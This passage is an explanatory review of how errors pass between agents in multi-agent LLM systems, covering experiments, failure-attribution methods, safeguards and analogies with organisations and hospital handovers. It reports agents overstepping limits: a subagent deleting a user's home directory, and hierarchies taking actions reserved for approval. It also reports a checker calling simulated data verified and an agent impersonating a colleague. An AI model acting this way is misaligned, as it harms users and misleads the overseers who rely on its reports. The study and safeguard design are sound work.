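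An extra agent that inspected the work helped only if it could see the problem, in which case it raised accuracy by 28 to 61 percentage points. An inspector that couldn't see the problem changed no results with either Qwen model. It lowered accuracy by 19 points with Phi-4 and 13 with Llama when no error had been planted. In terms of the simple model, a reviewer without evidence can introduce errors into correct messages while fixing hardly any faulty ones.

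Giving agents all the earlier messages as well as the problem made no detectable difference with three models and lowered Llama's score by 7.5 points. Bu and colleagues point out that the earlier messages also contain the error.

These were small models with their reasoning mode turned off, and three of the four did better with one direct call than with the four-agent chain, even without a planted error. The tasks also made recovery unusually easy, because each problem's text contained everything needed to solve it. In the supplier comparison, the orchestrator has the user's request, but it needs the contract to find out where supplier D stores its data.

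### Losses without a planted error

The same team measured what ordinary handoffs cost in Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Decomposition Tax*.

One study ran 21 open models on 200 problems from each of two sets of maths questions, once with each agent seeing only the previous message and once with every agent also seeing the problem. It calls the difference in accuracy between the two setups the decomposition tax.

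The largest loss from withholding the problem from agents was 40.5 points, for Gemma 3 12B on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems. It solved 15.0% when agents saw only messages, 55.5% when they also saw the problem, and 79.5% in a single call. The loss was clearly above zero for 17 of the 20 models tested in this four-agent chain. Gemma 4 12B, a newer model that solves 86.5% of the problems in one call, still lost 37 points. None of the models has more than 24 billion parameters, so the figures may not apply to today's best models.

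In a three-agent chain, asking the first agent to list the numbers and the question lowered Gemma 3 12B's score by 36.5 points. Asking it to include "every relationship stated between them" reduced the loss to 7 points. Suppose Ann has 12 apples, three times as many as Ben. If the message lists only the numbers 12 and 3, the next agent can't tell whether to multiply or divide.

The results also depended on which agent saw the problem again. In a chain with one especially lossy handoff, showing the problem to the agent after that handoff worked better than showing it to the agent before, for all seven models on both sets of questions. On MATH-500, showing it to the earlier agent was slightly worse than not showing it again at all, presumably because the lossy handoff discarded whatever that agent had gained. Showing agents only half of the problem recovered almost nothing.

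### When a message overrides better evidence

An agent that can see the problem won't necessarily rely on it. In the planted-error experiment, Phi-4 scored 24 points higher when the researchers replaced the faulty message with meaningless filler of the same length, although it could see the problem both times.

Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, studied how one agent's draft affects the next agent's answer. The first agent drafted an answer, and the second, which had the passages or database description it needed, gave the final one. They tested five models as the second agent on five sets of questions, and compared the answers each model gave when the draft was hidden, shown, or rewritten to reach the opposite conclusion.

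The receiver could reliably answer correctly on its own in 2,667 cases. Seeing the draft made it switch to a wrong answer in 297 of them (11.1%). The rate was 32% for the worst combination of model and question set. Many of the drafts were correct, so the rate for wrong drafts alone must be higher. The researchers examined 82 of the switches and found that the receiver had copied the draft's wrong answer in 77.

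The obvious defences didn't reliably work. The researchers labelled the draft as unverified tool output, told the receiver to prioritise its own evidence, had it answer before reading the draft, and asked it to reason step by step. In the reasoning they examined, receivers typically cited the right evidence but still adopted the wrong answer.

Ignoring all messages doesn't solve the problem either, because removing a correct draft lowered accuracy by 21 to 25 points. Even wrong drafts can help. On one set of questions, wrong drafts from Kimi K2.6 raised the receiver's score by 19 points on questions it couldn't answer alone, but lowered it by 23 points on those it could. Where they helped, the draft's reasoning usually mentioned the right answer despite reaching the wrong conclusion. Averaged over all the questions, drafts made almost no difference to a receiver with its own evidence, because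 the help and the harm nearly cancelled out.

### When errors fade along a chain

Errors can also shrink as agents revise each other's work. In *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026), chains of two or three agents answered questions on topics such as photosynthesis and black holes. Each agent saw the original question and all the earlier answers. Across 250 three-agent chains, a score for unsupported claims (from 0 to 1) fell from 0.422 after the first agent to 0.272 after the third. From one agent to the next, 54.6% of tracked claims became more accurate or more cautious, and 7.3% got worse.

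The last score was 0.64 times the first. This ratio directly measures whether errors grew, while Kim and colleagues' amplification figure of 17.2 estimates extra work. Although the score improved, factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769 along the same chains. Later agents deleted or overcorrected 15.2% of the claims, so some of the improvement came from saying less.

The experiment also can't separate the effect of revision from that of changing models. Each model's average score matches the average for one position in the chain, which implies that GPT-5.3 always answered first, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama 3 70B third. Llama might have made fewer unsupported claims in any position.

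*Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* (Hsu, Ku and Chen, October 2026) offers cleaner evidence that agents resist an inherited opinion when they have their own evidence. For each of 32 recall votes held in Taiwan in 2025, three agents in turn judged whether an official should be recalled, on a scale from −1 to +1. Each passed its judgment and a short reason to the next. All three had the same official evidence, but only the first saw ten social media comments, most in favour of recall.

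The comments moved the first agent by 0.171 towards recall. The shift was 0.105 for the second agent and 0.078 for the third, 54% smaller than for the first. The shift shrank less when every agent could see the comments. Most of the influence came from the written reason, since later agents barely moved when earlier ones passed on only their judgment and confidence.

This result is compatible with the copying Gong and colleagues found. Receivers changed only 42% of the inherited judgments that differed from what they would have concluded alone. An agent's own evidence reduces the effect of a mistaken message but often doesn't eliminate it.

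Hsu and colleagues also found that a receiver repeated the previous agent's judgment 76% of the time when both used the same model and 53% when they used different ones. Copies of a model probably interpret evidence the same way. A reviewer built on the sender's model may therefore accept an error even if it doesn't rely too heavily on the sender, because it would have made the same error itself. The agents that kept voting for the same wrong move in Checkers Jumping had this problem.

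### What 95 failed runs contained

Controlled experiments show what can happen at a handoff. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studied complete runs of multi-agent systems. It traced the main fault in 95 failed runs from its origin to the point where the failure became visible.

The faults usually began early. In the collection that supplied most of the records, the median starting point was 18% of the way through the run. Errors were reused a median of five times before the visible failure, counting reuse by the agent that made them. The most common origins were bad decisions made despite adequate information (42%) and invented facts or results (26%). In a fifth of the runs by automatically assembled teams, a manager agent gave its group a garbled or different task instead of the real question.

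In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed. Agents acted on this evidence in only seven runs. In 41 runs, an agent received the evidence but never mentioned it, and in 19, an agent acknowledged it but carried on. One checking agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically, the orchestrator detected that the team was stuck in a loop and changed the next action, but kept the false premise that had caused the loop.

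The researchers describe another run, outside the sample, in which an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Its later steps looked reasonable to it because it believed it had asked Alex.

These figures don't measure how often agents catch errors in general. The sample contains only failures, and the researchers traced the fault that reached the end, so they mostly left out errors that agents repaired. Agents had repaired other errors in several of the runs. A separate instance of Claude traced each run, and the researchers checked its labels mainly by comparing them with existing human labels. In these failed runs, the information needed to stop the error was usually available, but agents rarely used it.

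### Finding the agent and step responsible

A developer who wants to fix a system has to find out where it went wrong. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, turned this into a test called Who&When, with 184 failed runs. Let *Z* be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. A mistake at step *t* is decisive if

*Z*(original run) = 1 and *Z*(run with step *t* corrected) = 0.

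The task is to name the earliest decisive mistake and the agent that made it. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the runs and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels. Among the automated methods tested, the highest accuracy was 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the exact step. Some methods did worse than guessing.

Results have improved considerably since then. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave recent models the records and asked them directly which agent and which step caused the failure. On long runs, the models named the right agent 57% to 82% of the time but the right step only 25% to 39% of the time.

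In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) have a model first map how information moved between steps, then trace backwards from the visible failure and look for the correction that would have prevented it. Using the old model GPT-4o, their method, EMFA, found the step that caused the failure about as often as Claude Opus 5 did when asked directly.

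*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) has the best result on the full set, and its method also maps which steps used which information. In one run, a team of agents had to count the films that appeared in two rankings. A web agent retrieved the right table, but another agent overlooked the film *Demon Slayer* in it, so the final answer was five instead of six. DeFA checked the second agent's reading against the table and traced the mistake to the step that compared the rankings, rather than to the search or the final answer.

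| Method | Runs | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | Long | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| Random guess | Short | 29.1% | 19.1% |
| Best results in the original Who&When study | All | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| EMFA with GPT-4o | Long | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| EMFA with GPT-4o | Short | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, asked directly | Long | 82.1% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 5, asked directly | Short | 66.7% | 50.8% |
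| DeFA with GLM-5.2 | All | 72.3% | 52.7% |

The rows are only roughly comparable, because the Opus 5 figures come from a subset that seems to include just 28 long runs.

On part of a newer test, Who&When Pro, DeFA identified the agent at fault in 85.4% of cases and the faulty step in 80.3%. That test is easier. According to *ReCast* (2026), the test's creators made each failure by inserting one error into a successful run, whereas a natural failure often contains several mistakes. On the part that Deng and colleagues used, a model simply given the whole record finds about 70% of the faulty steps.

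A model's internal activity may also contain information about a failure that its answers leave out. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of small open models as they read the records. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the classifier found the right step in 48% of short runs, while the model's own answers were right at most 14% of the time. The comparison favours the classifier because it was trained on labelled failures.

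Flaws in the test may cause part of the remaining error. Wang and colleagues found that 26 of the 58 long runs ended when a content filter stopped the orchestrator. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then produced a final answer that no agent had written. In 21 of those 25 runs, the labels attribute the failure to an agent other than the orchestrator. The records also include what agents wrote but omit some of what they received. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) estimates that this missing input makes reliable attribution impossible in at least 21% of the runs.

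### What a person at the top can see

Attribution methods start from a run that somebody already knows has failed. The employee who receives the supplier comparison doesn't know that the run failed, and if the answer looks plausible, nobody has a reason to investigate.

Checking only the final answer therefore catches errors visible in it, such as a missing supplier or an impossible price. It doesn't reveal whether the agents followed the rules along the way, since the outcome can be good even after a damaged handoff. It may not even reveal whether an agent wrote the answer, as in the runs that a content filter stopped.

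A reviewer who also reads the orchestrator's messages can see its plan and its reasons, but these depend on the reports it received. The reasons can also be misleading. In the recall experiment, only 4.9% of the first agent's explanations repeated a claim from the comments it had seen, yet its judgment shifted by nearly the full amount even when its explanation repeated none. Similarly, if an agent cites the right evidence but then copies a wrong answer, a reviewer who checks only the citations will miss the error.

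An overseer needs access to the briefs, the reports and the evidence behind the reports. It can use the brief to tell whether a subagent answered the wrong question or answered the right one badly, and the evidence to check whether the report overstated what the subagent had found.

Nobody can read all of this for every run, and automated attribution can narrow the search but not replace it. A reviewer who opened only the step DeFA identified would find the decisive mistake in about half of the failed runs. Also reading the three steps on either side would raise this to 72% of failed runs. Attribution is harder in long runs, which are the ones people most need help with. Identifying the right agent is easier than identifying the right step but less useful, because an agent may have acted dozens of times. A developer who knows only which agent failed can't tell whether to change its brief,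 its tools or the model it runs on.

In the supplier comparison, the final table and the orchestrator's messages both contain "D: EU", while the doubt about D's location appears only in the storage subagent's record. An overseer who reads only the table and the messages sees that they agree, although both come from the same unsupported report.

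## Which safeguards repair the losses

No single safeguard would correct all three faults in the supplier comparison. Giving the pricing subagent the employee's own words would have made it clear that EU storage was compulsory. The orchestrator could have found that nothing supported "D: EU" by opening the pages behind the report. The team could have caught supplier B's backups in Virginia only with a list of requirements that mentioned backups. Voting would have done little to fix the first and third faults, because all the voters would have worked from the same brief.

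### Giving every agent the original request

Attaching the user's request to a faulty brief is the repair that adds the least overhead. It worked well and added little overhead in the planted-error experiment by Bu and colleagues, but the problems in that experiment were only a few sentences long. A real request may be spread over a long conversation, and passing on the whole conversation brings back the clutter that delegation removes.

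*AOrchestra* (2026) compared three ways of briefing subagents on 50 tasks from GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants. The subagents received only an instruction, everything the orchestrator had seen, or the parts the orchestrator selected. Selection worked best, but it depends on the orchestrator's judgment of what matters, and a faulty brief often begins with a mistake in that judgment. A reasonable compromise is to copy the user's requirements word for word and select from the rest.

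### Checking each action against the request

An agent can have the user's request and still violate it, so some safeguards check what agents do. In July 2026 a user asked a Codex agent to clean up one project folder, and a subagent deleted most of the user's home directory. *MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites this case and tests two ways of preventing such actions.

One study tested agents on 600 office tasks in which the user asked for some work and reserved other actions for later approval. For example, an agent might be asked to draft a referral letter but not fax it until the user approved, although it had tools for both. Averaged over five models, single agents took a reserved action in 0.4% of tasks and hierarchies in 11.7%. The rate for hierarchies was 2.7% with one layer of supervisors and 19.8% with three. The hierarchies also completed more of the required work. Their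 prompts told supervisors and workers to use every relevant tool before finishing, which may have encouraged them to take reserved actions.

The first handoff accounted for more than 70% of lost restrictions, however deep the hierarchy was. Extra layers mainly added agents that could act on an already faulty brief. A cautious model can hide the problem. With GPT-5.6 Sol in every role, the user's restriction was weak or missing in 44.7% of multi-agent runs, but hierarchies took a reserved action in only 1.0% of tasks. When the cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano worked under a Sol orchestrator, the kind of mixed team developers use to save money, the rate of reserved actions rose to 24.9%, compared with 9.4% for Nano in every role.

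In the first safeguard, a separate model reads only the user's request and the list of tools. It writes a rule for each tool that allows its use immediately, allows it after approval, or forbids it. If the user asks for a batch of payments to be prepared, for example, agents can read the payment queue immediately but need approval to pay anyone. The rules stay outside the hierarchy, where no brief can change them, and software checks every tool call against them. In the second safeguard, agents pass the rules down with their briefs, and each agent can tighten the rules for the agents below it but not loosen them.

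Rules kept outside the hierarchy reduced reserved actions for all five models and for the mixed team. For the mixed team, the rate across all multi-agent arrangements fell from 12.5% to 2.0%. These rules blocked at most 3.5% of the calls the work required and lowered completion by an average of 1.6 percentage points. Rules passed down with the briefs almost eliminated reserved actions, but they blocked up to 54.5% of required calls and lowered completion by up to 36.3 points. Agents couldn't foresee what the agents below them would need, so they took away too many permissions.

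Between 1% and 3% of tool calls in the experiment needed confirmation, and all of these were approved automatically, so the experiment doesn't measure how long a real user would take to answer. Rules on tool calls could enforce the ban on contacting suppliers, which a check of the final table can't do, but they wouldn't reveal that "D: EU" was unsupported.

### Keeping the source within reach

Agents can guard against faults in reports by passing on a file or a reference to the evidence. Liu's chains of agents lost much less information when the agent writing each note could read the full record. Some systems also give the final reader access to it.

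*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a method that stores a long text outside the model's context window. At first the model is given only the text's length, its opening and a way to access the rest. It writes code to search the text, cut it into pieces and ask another model about each piece. The answers also go into storage, so the main model doesn't have to read them all. The main model can return to the original text at any time, so it can recover details that a summary would have discarded before anyone knew whether they mattered.

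The table compares this approach with repeated summarising (compaction) and with the coding agent OpenCode, which received the text either in its prompt or as a file. All systems used GPT-5, and scores are out of 100.

| Task | Compaction | Recursive model | OpenCode, text in prompt | OpenCode, text in file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a large program | 58.0 | 62.0 | 18.0 | 64.0 |
| Research across 1,000 documents | 70.5 | 91.3 | 0.0 | 94.0 |
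| Classifying and counting entries | 46.0 | 56.0 | 32.0 | 52.0 |
| Finding matching pairs of entries | 0.1 | 58.0 | 3.1 | 4.8 |

On the first three tasks, OpenCode with a file did about as well as the recursive model, so most of the gain on those tasks comes from keeping the text available. The last task requires comparing nearly every pair of entries, and only the recursive approach handled it. The test puts compaction at a disadvantage because the much weaker GPT-5 nano wrote the summaries. GPT-5 itself is now an old model.

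The recursive model's cost is hard to predict. It averaged $0.11 per question about programs, compared with $1.31 for compaction, but on the research task it averaged $0.99, compared with $0.57 for compaction. On the counting task it averaged $0.43 with a standard deviation of $0.85, so some runs cost far more than the average.

In these tests, the model consulted the source because it had a question to answer. An orchestrator that reads "D: EU" has no such question, and access to the contract won't help if the orchestrator never opens it.

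### Turning requirements into conditions that code can check

A team can also write its requirements in a form that software can test. *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tried this on small invented business requests. Each request mixed two compulsory requirements with preferences, background details and a withdrawn rule. An orchestrator read the request, two subagents proposed values for three settings, and a merging agent made the final decision.

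One request about computer access included the rule "If 'security_review' is 1, then 'vendor_vpn' must be 0." The orchestrator first copied this sentence word for word. It then wrote the rule as a condition:

security_review = 1 → vendor_vpn = 0.

Software discarded any item whose quotation didn't appear in the request or whose condition wasn't valid. It then tested the merging agent's decision against every remaining condition. If both settings were 1, the decision failed, and the merging agent received the quoted rule and one chance to correct its answer. If the second answer also failed, the system made no decision. The researchers also tested digital signatures, which protect a list against tampering in transit but can't correct a requirement the orchestrator recorded incorrectly.

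Code was better than a model at finding violations. In 61 cases, Qwen3-8B's first decision broke a requirement after a misleading tool message. The code caught 78.7% of these, and a model acting as checker caught 59.0%. The code also raised far fewer false alarms in ordinary runs.

The next table shows the outcomes when nobody interfered. A structured message listed the requirements under fixed headings, without any check of the decision.

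| Model | Handoff | Correct decision | Broke a requirement | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Structured message | 43.8% | 56.2% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Checked list | 47.9% | 14.6% | 37.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Structured message | 97.2% | 2.8% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Checked list | 63.9% | 11.1% | 25.0% |
| gemma-4-12b | Structured message | 91.7% | 8.3% | 0% |
| gemma-4-12b | Checked list | 77.8% | 16.7% | 5.6% |

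With Qwen3-8B, the check mostly turned wrong decisions into refusals. The other two models already handled structured messages well, and they broke slightly more requirements with checked lists, though the difference was only three of 36 tasks for each model and could be chance. The drop in correct decisions was larger, especially for gpt-oss-20b, which failed to produce a usable list in eight of the 36 tasks. When a model instead checked gpt-oss-20b's decisions from structured messages, all 36 were correct. The advantage of checking with code rather than a model may therefore depend on how often the system makes mistakes and how well it writes the list.

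The remaining violations began when the orchestrator extracted the requirements. Given a perfect list, Qwen3-8B's team broke no requirements and got 60.4% of its decisions right. Of the 139 items in the lists that Qwen3-8B wrote itself, 54 were preferences it had marked as compulsory. This is the reverse of the fault that put supplier C on the shortlist. Requiring an exact quotation doesn't prevent it, because the preference is also in the request.

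Chen and colleagues added a check of the list itself. Among other things, it rejected a list if a sentence with a word such as "must" had no matching item, or if the quotation for a compulsory item had no such word. In ordinary runs this left no violations with Qwen3-8B or gemma-4-12b and one with gpt-oss-20b. The check refused 45.8% of requests with Qwen3-8B, 22.2% with gemma-4-12b and 11.1% with gpt-oss-20b. Only 4 of the 22 requests refused with Qwen3-8B would otherwise have ended in a correct decision. But the test requests followed the same sentence patterns used to design the check, and real users write less predictably.

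In the supplier comparison, a condition that all data and backups must be in the EU would exclude supplier C. Supplier D would pass because its table entry is "EU". To catch that fault, the list would also have to require a quotation from the contract for each location.

### Repairing a message before it arrives

*BRIDGE* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2026) checks the handoffs between agents. It starts with a list of the facts a task requires and the agent that should supply each one. It then follows messages and tool results to find facts that no agent has produced, that went to the wrong agent, or that the recipient received but didn't use. It can ask the sender for the fact, fetch it, or add it to the next message.

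Unnecessary repairs can disrupt work that is going well, so BRIDGE uses a repair only if it helped often enough in trials. In those trials, the researchers planted faults in earlier runs and continued each run with and without the repair. After making a repair, BRIDGE checks whether the missing fact has arrived and sends the original message if it hasn't.

On SILO-BENCH, a test in which agents have to pool information, teams using DeepSeek V4.1 Flash succeeded 63.3% of the time without BRIDGE and 75.6% with it. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the rates were 68.9% and 77.8%. On TeamBench, where agents have separate roles, BRIDGE raised DeepSeek's success rate by 11.1 percentage points and GPT's by 5.5. When the researchers made BRIDGE attempt a repair at every opportunity, DeepSeek's success rate on SILO-BENCH fell to 56.7%, below its rate without BRIDGE. It fell to the same level when they removed the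 confirmation step. Either drop could be due to chance, but there was little to gain from attempting every repair, because 87.5% of the repairs that BRIDGE declined to make would have changed nothing.

In the trials with DeepSeek, adding information to the next message rescued 12 of 25 runs. It helped when the recipient had overlooked something it had already received, but not when the evidence was missing. Asking the sender rescued only 8 of 52 runs and wasn't worthwhile under BRIDGE's rule. BRIDGE therefore seems better at reminding agents of what they have than at recovering what a sender left out. Such reminders address a real problem, since in the failed runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues studied, agents often ignored evidence they had received.

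BRIDGE also needs somebody to list the necessary facts in advance. If the list for the supplier comparison doesn't mention backups, the software won't find anything missing from supplier B's entry.

### Google DeepMind's proposal for delegation

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, combines many such safeguards in one framework but includes no experiments. *AESP* (2026), which proposes a payment system for agents, describes the framework as a conceptual treatment that leaves implementation open.

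Under the proposal, a delegating agent should keep splitting a task until it can verify each part precisely, for example with a software test. It should specify the other agent's role and limits, how often that agent must report, and what evidence will show that the work is complete. It should also choose an agent of proven ability, grant it only the permissions the work requires, monitor its work, and replace it if necessary.

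The agent receiving a task has duties too. It should decline the task if it can't supply the required evidence, and question an ambiguous instruction before acting on it. If it delegates further, it must verify the delegated work, remain responsible for it and send a signed statement about it back up the chain.

Other researchers have tested some of these ideas separately:

- **Narrowing permissions at each handoff.** The closest test is the version of MasDrift's rules that travelled with the briefs, which blocked a lot of required work. There, a model chose the restrictions at each handoff. The proposal's own example, read-only access to one folder, is simpler and might cause less trouble.
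- **Verifying results against precise conditions.** Chen and colleagues found that this prevents violations if the conditions are right, though the system then refuses many requests.
- **Questioning unclear instructions.** Su and colleagues retested the question-asking module by Lin and colleagues. It raised success on TeamBench by 2 to 4 percentage points and lowered it on SILO-BENCH by 2 to 3.
- **Writing the assignment as a contract.** *Software Delegation Contracts* (2026) sets out a pilot that compares a well-written ordinary request with a contract containing the same task information. The contract adds forbidden actions, expected tests and required evidence.

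These studies don't test the proposal's more ambitious parts, such as markets in which agents bid for work, records of their reputations, and chains of signed statements.

Two parts of the proposal could make miscommunication worse. Splitting a task until every part is easy to check creates more handoffs and can separate facts that belong together. Separate checks could confirm Supplier A's price and the location of its data centre without revealing that the price isn't available in the EU. The signed statements are also a risk because they are summaries. The paper's example gives a subtask's name, a quality score of 0.87 and the computing time used, but no evidence a reader could examine.

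Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that the negotiation and checking could take more effort than a simple task is worth, and they would let short, low-stakes tasks skip the procedure. They also warn that people who receive too many requests for approval may start approving them without reading.

### What each safeguard costs and leaves unsolved

The costs below come from different experiments, so they show only roughly how the safeguards compare.

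| Safeguard | Fault it addresses | Measured cost | Fault it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original request attached to each brief | A requirement that the brief omits or softens | About 60 tokens for a short problem, and more clutter for a long conversation | An agent that misreads or ignores the request |
| Rules from the request, checked at every tool call | Actions the user didn't authorise | 7% to 19% more tokens, up to two minutes more per run, up to 3.5% of required calls blocked | Wrong or unsupported facts |
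| Stored source in place of a summary | Details that a summary leaves out | From a twelfth of the cost of compaction to three times as much | Omissions that nobody thinks to look for |
| Checkable list, tested by code | A final decision that breaks a stated requirement | About 22% more tokens, a few seconds more per run, no decision on 6% to 38% of requests | Requirements wrongly extracted, and false facts that satisfy the conditions |
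| BRIDGE's repairs | Facts that are missing, misdirected or unused | 2% to 5% more tokens in the cheaper tests, and new trials for each model | Facts that nobody listed as necessary |

All of these safeguards start from what the user said or what an agent found. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can build AI agents, separates facts that an orchestrator failed to pass on from facts it never obtained. In 25 failures, the finished program didn't return a required field. In all 25, the orchestrator had never obtained the field's name from the person who knew it, so a better handoff couldn't have supplied it. Similarly, if the employee never said whether backups count as customer data, attaching the request to every brief would still leave every subagent unsure.

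## How far the comparison with human organisations holds

Psychologists and economists have studied how companies, armies and hospitals lose information between ranks for about a century. Their findings about messages themselves probably apply to AI agents too, since anyone who shortens a message leaves something out, whatever their motives. Their findings about people who distort what they pass on because they want a promotion or fear blame may not apply, because an agent has no career to protect.

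### Williamson's model of control loss

In 1967 the economist Oliver Williamson asked why companies don't grow without limit. He blamed *control loss*: as an organisation gains levels, it carries out a shrinking share of its leader's intentions. His model, as van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn explain in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (2015), starts with α (alpha), the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate satisfies. If α is the same at every step down, an organisation with *n* levels carries out the share

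*A* = α^(*n*−1).

The fraction can also vary from step to step. If 90% of a top manager's instructions reach a middle manager intact, and 95% of those reach the worker, the worker receives 85.5% (0.90 × 0.95) of the original instructions.

Williamson gave two reasons for the loss. Each new level adds another retelling between the leader and the facts. As the organisation grows, a leader who is already fully occupied also has to accept less detail about each part and give it less detailed instructions. Williamson argued that the loss occurs even when everyone shares the leader's aims, and that conflicting aims make it worse. His model is therefore a natural one to apply to agents.

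A bigger organisation can still get more done despite control loss. Suppose each manager directs ten people and α is 0.9. An organisation with three levels has 100 workers, who do as much useful work as 81 would without control loss. A fourth level raises the number of workers to 1,000, who do the useful work of 729. Output grows ninefold while the wage bill grows about tenfold, so at some size adding another level costs more than it earns.

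The most profitable size depends heavily on wages. If a worker's wage is half the net value of what a perfectly directed worker produces, and each manager earns 1.5 times as much as the people directly below, Williamson's formula gives the highest profit with five levels. If the wage falls to a tenth of that net value, the best number of levels rises to 21, which would take more workers than there are people on Earth, so control loss no longer sets a practical limit on size.

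Cheap agent labour may not justify enormous hierarchies of agents, although the model might seem to favour them. In the model, misdirected work is merely wasted, but a subagent that contacts a supplier against instructions does harm. An employee who wants one correct recommendation also gains nothing from a greater volume of work.

Marris and Mueller argued that errors need not multiply, because monitoring could keep them in check. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject this because a copy can't be more faithful than its original. That is true if a manager relies only on reports, but a manager who visits the factory has another source. Similarly, agents in the experiment by Bu and colleagues recovered from a planted error once they could see the original problem. Williamson's formula therefore best describes an organisation in which nobody makes such checks.

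### Uncertainty absorption and self-interest

Doubts can disappear between ranks even if nobody wants to hide them. In *Organizations*, first published in 1958, March and Simon (1993) call this *uncertainty absorption*. It happens when someone draws a conclusion from a body of evidence and passes on only the conclusion. The next reader can't judge how well the evidence supports it and has to trust whoever drew it. The message "D: EU" in the supplier comparison is an example. It leaves out the subagent's doubt, so the orchestrator treats an inference as a fact.

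The economist Anthony Downs put more weight on motives. In *A Theory of Bureaucracy* (1964), he assumes that officials act out of self-interest at least part of the time. Some want power, income and prestige, while others want security and convenience. They distort the information they send to their superiors, and they interpret orders to suit themselves, their own section or a policy they care about.

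Downs expected these distortions to accumulate in a hierarchy with many levels. Top officials would get an overly optimistic picture that reflected their own preconceptions, and the lowest ranks might spend much of their time on things unrelated to the leaders' goals. He derived these hypotheses from his theory and gave no measurements. According to the economics website Econlib, Gordon Tullock, another economist who wrote about bureaucracy, also started from self-interest and drew on his nine years in the US Foreign Service.

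*Corporate Hierarchy and Vertical Information Flow Inside the Firm* (Reitzig and Maciejovsky, 2015) combines company data with experiments to study when hierarchy makes managers pass more information up and when it makes them pass less. One influence it examines is fear of evaluation. An agent may have nothing comparable, so even careful measurements of managers don't necessarily apply to agents.

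### What people lose when they try to be accurate

Experiments on retelling are a better guide, because the participants usually have nothing to gain from distortion. In the early twentieth century the psychologist Frederic Bartlett had people pass stories and arguments along a chain. Names and numbers rarely survived more than a few retellings, and some opinions turned into their opposites. The participants often believed they had left out only unimportant details. In one chain, 18 people redrew a picture of an owl, each working from the previous drawing, and the last drawing was recognisably a cat.

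Much of this comes from human memory, which agents don't share. An agent that restates a brief still has the brief in its context window. In Zeng's experiment, a strong model preserved at least 97.3% of the stated facts, including names and numbers, over six hops.

Graeber, Noy and Roth (2025), in *The Transmission of Reliable and Unreliable Information*, found a loss that is harder to attribute to poor memory. In online experiments with more than 5,000 participants, some listened to a one-minute economic forecast and recorded a voice message passing it on. They earned more if their message changed listeners' beliefs as much as the original did. The researchers varied the forecast's direction and how reliable it sounded, then measured what listeners believed after hearing the original or the retelling.

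Retelling removed 34% of the difference between high and low forecasts, but 91% of the difference between reliable and unreliable ones. Nearly every message included the forecast, but only about a third gave any sign of how reliable it was. Even among the longest tenth of the messages, which were about as long as the originals, fewer than 30% mentioned reliability.

When asked afterwards, the speakers remembered how reliable the forecast had sounded and thought this was as important to pass on as the forecast itself. It hadn't come to mind while they were speaking. When they saw a reminder on the recording screen to convey both, they passed on the reliability as fully as the forecast.

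Retelling made reliable forecasts sound less reliable and unreliable ones more reliable, by about the same amount. This made the forecasts hard to tell apart, though the retellings were no more confident on average. The orchestrator has the same difficulty when "EU" stands for both a contract clause and a marketing page. Fernandez's chain of agents, which rated nearly every political claim "half-true" or "barely-true", shows a similar pattern.

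People can also learn from each other's notes. In *Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations*, Tessler, Madeano and colleagues (2021) gave each player two lives in an unfamiliar video game and let them write a message for the next player. Later players got further, and the chains improved at much the same pace as individuals who had unlimited lives. Liu borrowed this design for agents and found that chains of agents learned less than a single agent with access to its own history. Together, the results show that handing over in writing doesn't inevitably cause a loss as large as the one Liu found. They don't show that people write better notes than agents, because the games and scoring differed.

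### Handovers in hospitals

Doctors and nurses hand over their patients at every change of shift, so hospitals have measured how much information is lost and tested ways to reduce the loss. In two small simulations, staff passed information about 12 invented patients through five handovers. *Pilot study to show the loss of important data in nursing handover* (Pothier, Monteiro and colleagues, 2005) tested nurses, and *An experimental comparison of handover methods* (Bhabra, Mackeith and colleagues, 2007) tested doctors. The table shows how much information remained after the fifth handover.

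| Method | Nurses | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Speech only | None (all lost after three handovers) | 2.5% |
| Speech, with the listener taking notes | 31% | 85.5% |
| Speech and a printed sheet | Nearly all | 99% |

The number of handovers was the same in every row, so the differences between rows came from the method. A printed sheet preserves information because each person receives the original text along with the latest retelling. Attaching the user's request to every brief gives agents the original text in the same way. Note-taking worked far better for the doctors than for the nurses, which suggests that the result depends on what the listener thinks is worth writing down.

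A sheet contains only what somebody has put on it, so the I-PASS programme also standardised what doctors tell each other. Its name stands for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver. In the last step, the incoming doctor restates the main points so the outgoing doctor can correct any misunderstanding before leaving.

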